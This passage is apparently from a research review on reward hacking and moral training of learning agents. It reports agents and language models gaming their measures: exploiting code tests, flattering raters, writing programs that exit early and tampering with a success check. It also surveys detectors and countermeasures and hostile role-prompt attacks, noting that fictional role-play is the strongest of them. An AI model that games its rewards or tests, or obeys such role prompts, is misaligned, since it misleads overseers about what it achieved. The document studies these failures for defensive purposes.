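When a rule applies to each period separately, an agent can gain by shifting its income or consumption between periods. *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020) simulated an economy whose agents gather materials, build houses and pay income tax. A separate learning program set the tax rates to balance equality with productivity. The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered the tax they paid on average.

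This works only if the tax rate on additional income falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 10 coins in each period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in total. If it earns 20 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 6. If the two rates were reversed, the steady earner would pay 2 and the alternating earner 6. Taxing average income over several periods would remove the advantage of alternating, but would require a record of past income.

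The sustainability score in Harvest has a similar weakness, because it depends only on when agents collect their apples. A group that waited until step 800 and then stripped the orchard would score about 900, compared with about 500 for steady harvesting. Perolat and colleagues used the score only to describe behaviour, which is safer than using it as a reward, because agents trained to maximize it would have learned to wait.

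An agent can also exploit a record of past shares that fades over time. If the record loses a tenth of its value each hour, a household that takes 10 extra units has a recorded excess of only 0.8 units a day later. It could take too much every evening and still appear deserving by the following afternoon.

### Altering the measure itself

An agent might change the number that describes an outcome instead of the outcome itself, which researchers call reward tampering. Some treat it as separate from gaming, but Skalse and colleagues consider it a special case of gaming and find the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state recorded its effects. They also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the program that judged its success.

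A false report can do more damage when agents share a measure. Suppose the three households report their own comforts, and the richest reports 0.45 instead of 0.9. The published equality rises from 0.83 to 0.89, and the richest household's equity reward rises from 0 to 0.06. The lie also changes what the poorest household learns. Its equity reward peaks when its comfort matches the average of the other two, and that average appears to have fallen from 0.75 to about 0.53, so it has less reason to seek more energy although their real comfort hasn't changed. Agents in the simulator can't do this, because the program calculates each comfort, but households that supplied their own figures could.

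Language models also game their scores. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models trained to write software had learned to exploit the tests that graded their code. Other models, trained on human ratings or on models of those ratings, have learned to write longer or more flattering answers because these score better. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), smaller models rewarded for fast programs learned to write ones that exited immediately without solving anything. These findings show that gaming isn't limited to simple agents in small grids, though they don't concern fairness or restraint.

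### Adding or multiplying rewards

A designer who expects agents to abstain can add a reward for comfort. How the two rewards are combined then matters a great deal. Compare three households, using Chaput and colleagues' weights of 0.8 for restraint and 0.2 for comfort:

| Household | Restraint | Comfort | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes nothing** | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
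| **Moderate** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| **Takes more** | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the reward is the sum of the restraint and comfort scores, the household that takes nothing beats the moderate one, because its perfect restraint makes up for having no comfort. Multiplying the scores instead gives that household zero. Chaput and colleagues included the product so that a high score on one value couldn't mask a low score on the other.

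Their results suggest it worked. With 26 buildings and yearly needs, their QSOM algorithm averaged 0.81 on the product. If neither factor can exceed 1, restraint and comfort must each have averaged at least 0.81. QSOM's 0.89 on the weighted sum is weaker evidence, because perfect restraint with an average comfort of 0.45 would give the same score.

Unlike the sum, however, the product ranks the greediest household in the table slightly above the moderate one. It also drops the priority for restraint that the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 expressed. To restore that priority, a designer would have to raise the factors to different powers, because multiplying either factor by a constant would change all the scores in the same proportion.

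A score of zero on one value also removes the incentive to do well on the other. A household with no comfort during a power cut gets a product of 0 no matter how much it takes, so it learns nothing about restraint from that hour.

Multiplying rewards causes worse problems when some of them are negative. Under the published formula, the over-consumption reward can fall to −0.20 when the neighbours take far too much. Multiplying it by comfort then gives −0.10 to a household with a comfort of 0.5 and −0.20 to one with a comfort of 1, even if the extra comfort came from its own battery. If the designer also multiplied by the equity reward, two negative rewards could produce a positive one. For the poorest household, multiplying an equity reward of −0.07 by −0.20 gives +0.014, and improving the equity reward to −0.04 would lower the result to +0.008. Rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1 before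 multiplying would prevent this.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Of these remedies, researchers tested only the product on moral values in the studies discussed here. The others come from work on different tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that Skalse and colleagues' definition makes almost every proxy hackable, so it can't help a designer tell a reasonable proxy from a bad one. They argue that designers choose proxies that track the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for travel time when people drive normally. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Under their definition, hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

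Their remedy is to penalize the agent for moving too far from the base policy. They compare how often the old and new policies take each action in each situation, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency

Dividing by the old frequency makes the penalty especially large for behaviour that used to be rare. Suppose a household used to take no energy in 2% of hours and now takes none in 50%. If we count only two outcomes, taking some energy or none, χ² is 11.8. If the household used to take none in 20% of hours, the same new policy would give a χ² of 0.56. The penalty would therefore discourage a household from abstaining if it rarely did so before, even if nobody had listed abstaining as a form of gaming.

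Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a small grid world, traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. In all of them, optimizing the proxy in the ordinary way produced a lower true reward than the base policy. Agents trained with the new penalty improved on the base policy. Penalizing changes in the situations an agent reaches also worked better than penalizing only changes in its actions, which was hard to tune in some environments.

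Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. Their method considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and trains the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of them. The resulting guarantee is

true improvement ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where P is the improvement in the proxy, and both improvements are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy improves by 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If χ² is 5, the lower limit is −1, so the true reward may have fallen substantially. The guarantee disappears entirely if the agent reaches situations that the base policy never visits.

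Liu and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds on the same kinds of task, including a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. Their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tests, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. Their main method had the highest average and the least variation across much of the range of correlations.

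A second version of their method assumes that the designer knows all the features that could matter but not their weights. It did well when this assumption held but lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature the designer hadn't listed. This is a serious limitation for moral values, because forgetting something that matters is one of the main ways a proxy goes wrong.

Designers also don't know r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. They note that Laidlaw and colleagues chose r by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do in practice.

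Neither method has a published test on fairness or restraint, and applying them there would raise a further difficulty, because someone has to supply a base policy. If the households in a street already take far too much, an agent that stays close to their habits will preserve much of the excess, and its policy could count as successful just by being slightly better than theirs.

Second, small individual changes can add up to a large change for the group. Suppose each of 26 households independently departs from its usual behaviour by a χ² divergence of 0.1. The divergence for their combined behaviour is then 1.1²⁶ − 1, or about 10.9. Each household would look almost unchanged, but their combined behaviour would be far from the behaviour on which the designer based the proxy.

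### Checking for gaming during training

A designer can also let agents optimize the proxy and watch for signs that they are gaming it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors for different kinds of gaming. One flags when the correlation between the proxy and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its expected level, and another flags unusual sequences of actions. They ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, mostly Atari games, simulated robots and navigation tasks.

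Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes. In this sample, 78.4% of the episodes the detectors flagged involved gaming, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the gaming episodes. The researchers' countermeasures reduced the frequency of gaming by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but lowered performance by 9.1%. The researchers expect worse results in practice, partly because agents may adapt to the detectors.

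A revised version from January 2026, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, replaces the six detectors with stress tests. Each test changes something that shouldn't affect quality, such as an answer's formatting, and checks whether the score changes. The two versions report the same precision and recall for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of that performance comes from the stress tests.

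A designer could apply the same idea in reverse to a moral measure by changing something that should matter, to see whether the score changes. Cutting every household's comfort from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves the equality score at 1, which shows before any training that an agent could level down without lowering the score. Changing where a household gets its energy would show that the over-consumption reward ignores deliberate purchases from the national grid. These tests can only find flaws that someone thinks to check for.

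The correlation detector has a different limitation, because it needs a measurement of the true objective. Shihab and colleagues had five experts agree on one for each environment. Fairness may have no such measurement, but a designer can keep several imperfect ones out of the reward and use them as checks. If equality rises while the lowest comfort falls, something has probably gone wrong. Adding the lowest comfort to the reward might fix that problem, but it would also give agents a reason to game the figure, making it less useful as a check.

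### Making one reward depend on another

Li and colleagues studied what happens when a designer adds an easier second reward to a main reward that is hard to earn. Suppose one action always earns the easy reward and earns the hard one 10% of the time. Another earns the hard reward 91% of the time and the easy one 10%. If each reward is worth 1, the first action averages 1.10 and the second 1.01, so the agent learns to favour the easy reward. If the hard reward represents what the designer mainly cares about, the agent now puts the secondary goal first because it can earn that reward slightly more reliably.

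They tested this on language models solving maths problems. The hard reward was for a correct answer. In one setting, the easy reward was for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). In the other, it was for a negative final answer, a deliberately flawed signal, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct:

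| Training reward | Short answers, larger model | Negative answers, larger model | Negative answers, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only** | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| **Equal sum** | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1** | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| **Both required** | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| **Li and colleagues' method** | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

When the rewards were weighted equally, the larger model's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, usually just a guess. Giving correctness nine times the weight prevented this collapse in the larger model in one setting, but not in the smaller model. In another test on the smaller model, lower weights for negative answers only delayed the collapse.

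This happens partly because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If none of four answers is correct but two are short, a weight of 0.1 on shortness gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. After rescaling, the short answers are encouraged as strongly as they would be with a weight of 1. Algorithms that don't rescale rewards this way, including QSOM, don't necessarily have the same problem.

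The "both required" rule gives 1 when an answer earns both rewards and 0 otherwise. When each reward is either 0 or 1, this is the same as the product, and it also failed. A long correct answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so the model gets no credit for solving a problem until it learns to be brief. The product's success in the smart grid may depend on graded scores that reward partial progress.

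Li and colleagues' solution makes the easier reward conditional on the main one, which they call the anchor:

R = anchor × (1 + λ × other reward) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, an answer gets 0 if it is wrong, 0.5 if it is correct but long, and 1 if it is correct and short. To choose the anchor, the method briefly trains the model on each reward separately and picks the reward that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that large changes are a sign of gaming. In every test, that reward was correctness. The larger model kept most of its accuracy, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

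The tests covered only maths and programming. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, where rewards are either 0 or 1, the method works for any positive λ. This result doesn't carry over to graded moral scores. With restraint as the anchor and λ = 1, the household that takes nothing scores 0.50 and the moderate household scores 0.68. With λ = 0.2, they score 0.83 and 0.76, so the household that takes nothing scores higher. The moderate household scores higher only when λ is above about 0.36, and a designer would have to recalculate that threshold for other combinations of restraint and comfort.

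The procedure for choosing the anchor could also favour the wrong value. Households that already take as much energy as they want would hardly change if trained on comfort alone, but would need new habits if trained on restraint. The procedure might therefore choose comfort simply because it requires less change.

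## Whether trained values hold up against other agents and in new situations

A reward can measure the right thing and still produce agents that fail when their circumstances change. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, guilty agents kept cleaning the river while selfish agents ate the apples. An agent's value has to hold up with partners who don't share it and guide the agent in situations unlike those in training, and an agent may succeed at one and not the other.

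### Choosing partners in a mixed population

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents together and let them choose whom to play. They used the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from their earlier study of pairs, and added an opposite for each of the four moral types. The opposites earn reward for a low total payoff, for betraying a cooperator, for unequal payoffs, or for defecting against anyone. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

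In every episode, each agent sees the last move of the other 15, picks a partner and plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. One neural network learns whom to pick and another learns how to play, both from the same reward. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

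Anastassacos and colleagues found that even purely selfish agents learned to cooperate when partner choice let others avoid them. The pressure to cooperate was weaker in the mixed populations, because some agents preferred to play with defectors.

The deontological agents lose reward only when they defect against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, so their safest partner is one who has just defected. They mostly picked aggressive agents and agents rewarded for a low total payoff, then cooperated with them and got nothing. Their rule allowed them to defect back, but they cooperated almost every time, perhaps because their networks carried over what they had learned from playing with cooperators.

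The deontological agents had the lowest payoffs of any type, although their moral reward was high in many populations. They obeyed the rule by avoiding the situations where it applied. This also made exploitation rewarding, and the aggressive agents earned especially large payoffs when most agents were deontological. A designer might prevent this by training the partner-choosing network on a different reward, such as the agent's own payoff, but the researchers did not test that.

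The selfish agents responded differently to each kind of moral majority:

| Majority type | Overall cooperation by the end | Behaviour of the selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | About 70% | Cooperation falls to about 10% |
| **Kindness** | About 70% | Defects almost always |
| **Deontological** | About 60% | Defects almost always |
| **Equality** | Lower than in the other three | Cooperates nearly 40% of the time |

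Only the equality agents had a large and lasting effect on selfish ones. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own behaviour, since they cooperated about 40% of the time. A likely reason is that equality agents learn to defect against defectors, as they did in the study of pairs, while kind agents don't.

The equality majority did less for the population as a whole. Mutual defection was as common as mutual cooperation, and average equality never rose above 0.7. With these payoffs, a round in which only one player defects scores 0 for equality and any other round scores 1, so one player exploited the other in at least 30% of rounds. The lower of the two payoffs in each pair was highest on average, at around 1.5, with utilitarian or kind majorities, though the equality majority also did fairly well.

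Partner choice could also disrupt cooperation among kind agents, even though the kindness reward always favours it. These agents defected more and more over a long period before they settled on cooperating. The researchers attribute this to defectors being more likely to be picked at that stage, which changed once many agents had learned to avoid them.

An agent's reputation in this experiment depends only on its last move, so a defector can repair it by cooperating once. In the population with a selfish majority, most types of agent picked selfish partners about as often as they picked others. The agents also never stopped learning, so the experiment shows how values fare when all the agents adapt to one another. It doesn't show whether agents trained among friendly partners would keep cooperating if a designer froze their policies and moved them into a hostile group.

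### Teaching a language model one game

An agent that learns the Prisoner's Dilemma as a Q-learning table can't use that table in another game. A language model receives each game as text, so it can at least attempt games it has never played. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether what a model learns from moral rewards in one game carries over to others.

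The researchers trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt contained the payoffs, both players' previous moves and a question about which action would achieve the highest possible score. The researchers labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2" and never named the game, so that the model couldn't just recall textbook discussions of it. They kept the question about the highest score when they used moral rewards, so the model had to learn to cooperate despite an instruction that, read literally, often favoured defecting.

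The main opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. The researchers trained the model for 1,000 episodes with each reward and averaged the results over five runs:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| **Game payoff** | To defect |
| **Deontological** (with a penalty of 3) | To cooperate, and almost never to break the rule |
| **Utilitarian** | To cooperate |
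| **Game payoff plus deontological penalty** | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding betrayal of a cooperator |

The combined reward favours tit-for-tat. If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, defecting earns 1 or −2 after the penalty, depending on the opponent's current move, while cooperating earns 3 or 0. If the opponent defected, there is no penalty, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

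The result for the game payoff is more surprising. A far-sighted selfish player would cooperate against tit-for-tat, because steady cooperation earns 3 a round, while steady defection earns 4 once and 1 from then on. The model probably learned only from the immediate payoff of each answer, so its "selfish strategy" was also short-sighted.

To see whether a model could unlearn that strategy, the researchers trained it on game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose but did not reach the level of models trained only on moral rewards. In later tests on matrix games, the retrained models played much like those models. When a prompt mentioned a game and the opponent's last move but no payoffs, the model retrained with the deontological reward tended to answer defection with defection, as the selfish model did, so it had apparently kept some of the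 old strategy. The model trained only on the deontological reward tended to answer cooperation with cooperation.

### Which strategies carried over

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the moral reward the model got.

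The deontological model had very little deontological regret in any game. The utilitarian model had just as little, because it almost always cooperated, and betraying another agent requires defecting. Low deontological regret therefore doesn't show which of the two values a model has learned.

The utilitarian model's own value is easier to check. The table gives the total payoff for both players, and the average total if the model always makes the same move against an opponent that cooperates half the time:

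| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model cooperates | Average if the model defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| **Chicken** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Defective Coordination** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Of the four new games, Defective Coordination is the only one where a utilitarian should prefer to defect, but the model kept cooperating. In the other three, a model that cooperates regardless of the payoffs does as well as one that compares the players' combined payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that training on a game where cooperation is always best for the group may have biased the model toward cooperating in general.

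Other tests suggest that the models had tied their behaviour to the names and order of the actions. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperation, the selfish model kept choosing "action2" and appeared very moral, while the morally trained models appeared less moral. With the new names, reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, but reversing only one made little difference.

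The models transferred their strategies to a version that gave the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, without any numbers, their choices became more random but still leaned in the trained direction. Cleaning was labelled "action3" and waiting for the flatmate "action4", so a model could produce that leaning by favouring the label "action3" without understanding the situation. The researchers raise this possibility for prompts that had no payoffs at all, where the deontological model also strongly favoured "action3".

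### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the choice

A model that explains its choice might learn the principle behind it instead of a preferred move. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) reward both the choice and the explanation. They used 680 two-option dilemmas on which people disagree. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices served as the correct answers for each theory. The answers differed between theories on 171 dilemmas, of which An and Du used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

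An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, for each theory. A choice that matches the theory earns 3 points, a choice that doesn't loses 1, and an unclear answer loses 3. Each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning adds 0.3, up to 2 points for keywords. A wrong choice with enough keywords therefore earns 1 point, less than the 3 for a correct choice with none. An and Du conclude that keywords can't make up for a wrong choice, but a model that can't reliably pick the correct choice still gains by using them.

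The test prompt named no theory. These are the scores before training and at the best point during training:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| **Trained as a utilitarian** | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| **Trained as a deontologist** | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. An and Du suggest that the original model already leaned so strongly toward virtue ethics that it had little room to improve.

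The scores are not percentages of correct choices. An and Du calculate how often the model's choices match each theory, then convert the three results into shares that add up to 1:

share of theory f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)

Here s is a theory's match rate, the sum covers all three theories, and a smaller τ exaggerates differences in match rate. If τ were 0.1, match rates of 0.80, 0.42 and 0.42 would give the first theory a share of about 0.96. An and Du also used the same 50 dilemmas to pick each model's best point in training and to report its scores. This matters most for the deontological model, which peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

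A simple shortcut could explain some of the improvement. Across all 680 dilemmas, the first option is the deontological answer in 74.7% and the utilitarian answer in 58.5%, a difference of about 110 dilemmas. This difference must come from the 171 dilemmas where the theories disagree. In at least 64% of those, the deontological answer must be the first option and the utilitarian answer the second. Unless the test shuffled the options, a model could do fairly well by learning to prefer the first or the second option. It could also learn to act rather than refuse, since the first option is often a refusal. In one example, the first option is to refuse to kill a wounded enemy and the second is to kill him.

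### Training on worked examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use no reward during training. They write down a utility function, calculate the best strategy for many different payoffs, and train OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate the worked solutions. Their selfish agent maximizes its own expected payoff. Their moral agent maximizes

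U = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy

with κ = 0.5. The second term comes from Kant's idea that people should act on principles they would want everyone to follow.

Each agent learned from 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. Lu and colleagues then tested each agent on that game and two new ones, a trust game and an ultimatum game. In the trust game, a player who has received an investment can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between an equal and an unequal split.

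| Behaviour | Original GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates after the other player cooperates** | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Returns money in the trust game** | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Accepts an unequal split** | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the familiar game, the moral agent's cooperation varied with the payoffs. After the other player had cooperated, it cooperated only 32% of the time when exploiting a cooperator paid 90, being exploited paid 10 and mutual cooperation paid 45. The utility function favours defection there, since each player would average 50, rather than 45, if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second. When mutual cooperation paid 55, the agent cooperated every time, although the utility function still slightly favours defection under the beliefs used in the training examples. The agent seems to have learned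 an approximation of the function.

The approximation did not transfer well. A selfish player should never return money in the trust game, but the selfish agent returned it 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an unequal split leaves the responder with 10 instead of between 15 and 40, so both formulas favour accepting. The selfish agent never accepted the lowest offer, and the moral agent accepted it 2% of the time. The original GPT-4o had accepted it 54% of the time, so training moved both agents away from their formulas.

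The selfish agent also always cooperated when it moved first, even though its own stated beliefs made defection more profitable. Lu and colleagues think their choice of examples may be responsible. They had included many cases where cooperating first was the best move, to distinguish the selfish agent from other types. The agent may have learned that cooperating first is usually best, without calculating whether defection would pay more.

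Lu and colleagues had first tried telling GPT-4o to be selfish or moral, but its behaviour did not respond consistently to the payoffs. Training had broader effects. In a simulated market with two sellers, the moral agent set the lowest prices and changed them least between prompts that encouraged collusion and prompts that encouraged competition. They also report better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

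### Hostile role prompts

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested whether morally trained models stay moral when a prompt assigns them an immoral role. An attacker could insert such a prompt through a document the model retrieves or the output of another program. Singh put the prompts in the model's system message, where instructions usually have the most influence. The five prompts relied on pragmatic argument, claimed authority, fictional role-play, inverted morality or a direct order.

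Singh trained Gemma models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some models received only the game payoff. Others also received a reward for following the deontological rule, or a score from 0 to 4 for the quality of their moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave these scores, and nobody had checked them against human moral judgments.

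The tests were short stories with four possible actions, each rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and other ethical faults. The table shows how much the average fault score rose under attack for the 27-billion-parameter model. The two columns come from separate experiments with different numbers of stories:

| Training reward | No hostile prompts in training (30 stories) | Hostile prompts in 25% of training episodes (205 stories) |
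|---|---|---|
| **No training** | +0.162 | +0.175 |
| **Game payoff only** | +0.153 | – |
| **Random numbers** | – | +0.168 |
| **Payoff and deontological rule** | +0.032 | +0.045 |
| **Payoff and judged reasoning** | +0.031 | +0.030 |

Moral training therefore prevented most of the harm even when it included no hostile prompts. In the second experiment, the random reward covered the same range as the judge's scores but made almost no difference. Training with that reward included the same exposure to hostile prompts, so exposure alone was not enough to make the model resist them.

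The smaller Gemma model improved too, though the size of the effect was less certain. The Llama results also suggested an improvement but were too imprecise to confirm it.

Fictional role-play remained the most effective attack. In the second experiment, naming a well-known ruthless character in the prompt raised the fault score of the model trained on judged reasoning from 0.045 to 0.167, compared with 0.280 for the untrained model. The same model almost completely resisted prompts with an unnamed character. Its training had included unnamed characters but not named ones, although named characters were also harder to resist in the first experiment, where training had included neither.

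Moral training also lowered the large model's accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgment, from 78% to 66.5% in the first experiment. A model that had come to understand morality better should not have lost so much accuracy, so perhaps it mainly learned to resist instructions to behave badly.

Singh's study of the model's internal activity fits this reading. Adding a single pattern of activity from the trained model to the untrained one reproduced 83% of the average improvement under attack, but only 29% of the improvement against fictional role-play.

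The success of the deontological reward is hard to explain. The model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the moral part of its reward was positive in only 10 of 3,040 responses in the second experiment. Singh suggests that even rewards this rare can push training in a useful direction. The random control can't test this idea because it gave a reward for every response. Singh acknowledges that a fair comparison would need an equally rare reward with no moral content.

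### A value, a rule or a way to please the judge

A model can do well in these studies without having learned the intended value. It may have learned a rule that works in the training game, or the kind of reasoning its judge likes. The three possibilities predict different results when a researcher changes one part of the test:

| Change | The model learned the value | It learned a rule for one game | It learned to please the judge |
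|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap the names or order of the actions** | Its choice follows the payoffs | Its choice follows the name or position | Its reasoning still sounds moral, whatever it chooses |
| **Make defection better for the group** | A utilitarian model defects | It keeps cooperating | It gives a moral-sounding defence of either choice |
| **Ask people to rate its choices without seeing its reasoning** | Its ratings stay high | Its ratings are high only in familiar cases | Its ratings fall |

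Tennant and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model failed the first two tests, so it had probably learned a fixed rule. Lu and colleagues' moral agent responded to changing payoffs in the game it knew, which a fixed rule can't explain, but its rejections in the ultimatum game show that it had not learned the formula as a general principle. For An and Du's models, the easiest useful test would be to reverse the two options in each of the 50 dilemmas and see whether the choices change.

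Pleasing the judge can't fully explain Singh's results, because the judge scored reasoning only during training and the final scores came from fixed ratings of each action. The model trained on the deontological rule never had a judge, yet it was almost as resistant to attack. But Singh notes that the judge-trained model could have exploited its judge in several ways, such as writing longer answers, hedging or naming ethical theories. It could also have adopted Claude's moral opinions, which might differ from most people's. Training another model with a judge that rewards only clear writing would help show how much of the benefit depends on moral content. The fixed ratings also need checking, because they reflect the judgment of a single research group.

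Researchers could also make rules less useful during training. If the action that serves the value differs between games, and its name and position are randomized, a model can't succeed by always choosing "action1". Lu and colleagues came closest to this by giving every example different payoffs, but all their examples came from one game.

A model that passed all these tests could still do badly among other agents. The deontological agents in the mixed population followed their rule almost perfectly but ended up supporting the worst exploiters. None of these language-model studies let the model choose its partners, so they can't show whether it would also learn to seek out defectors.
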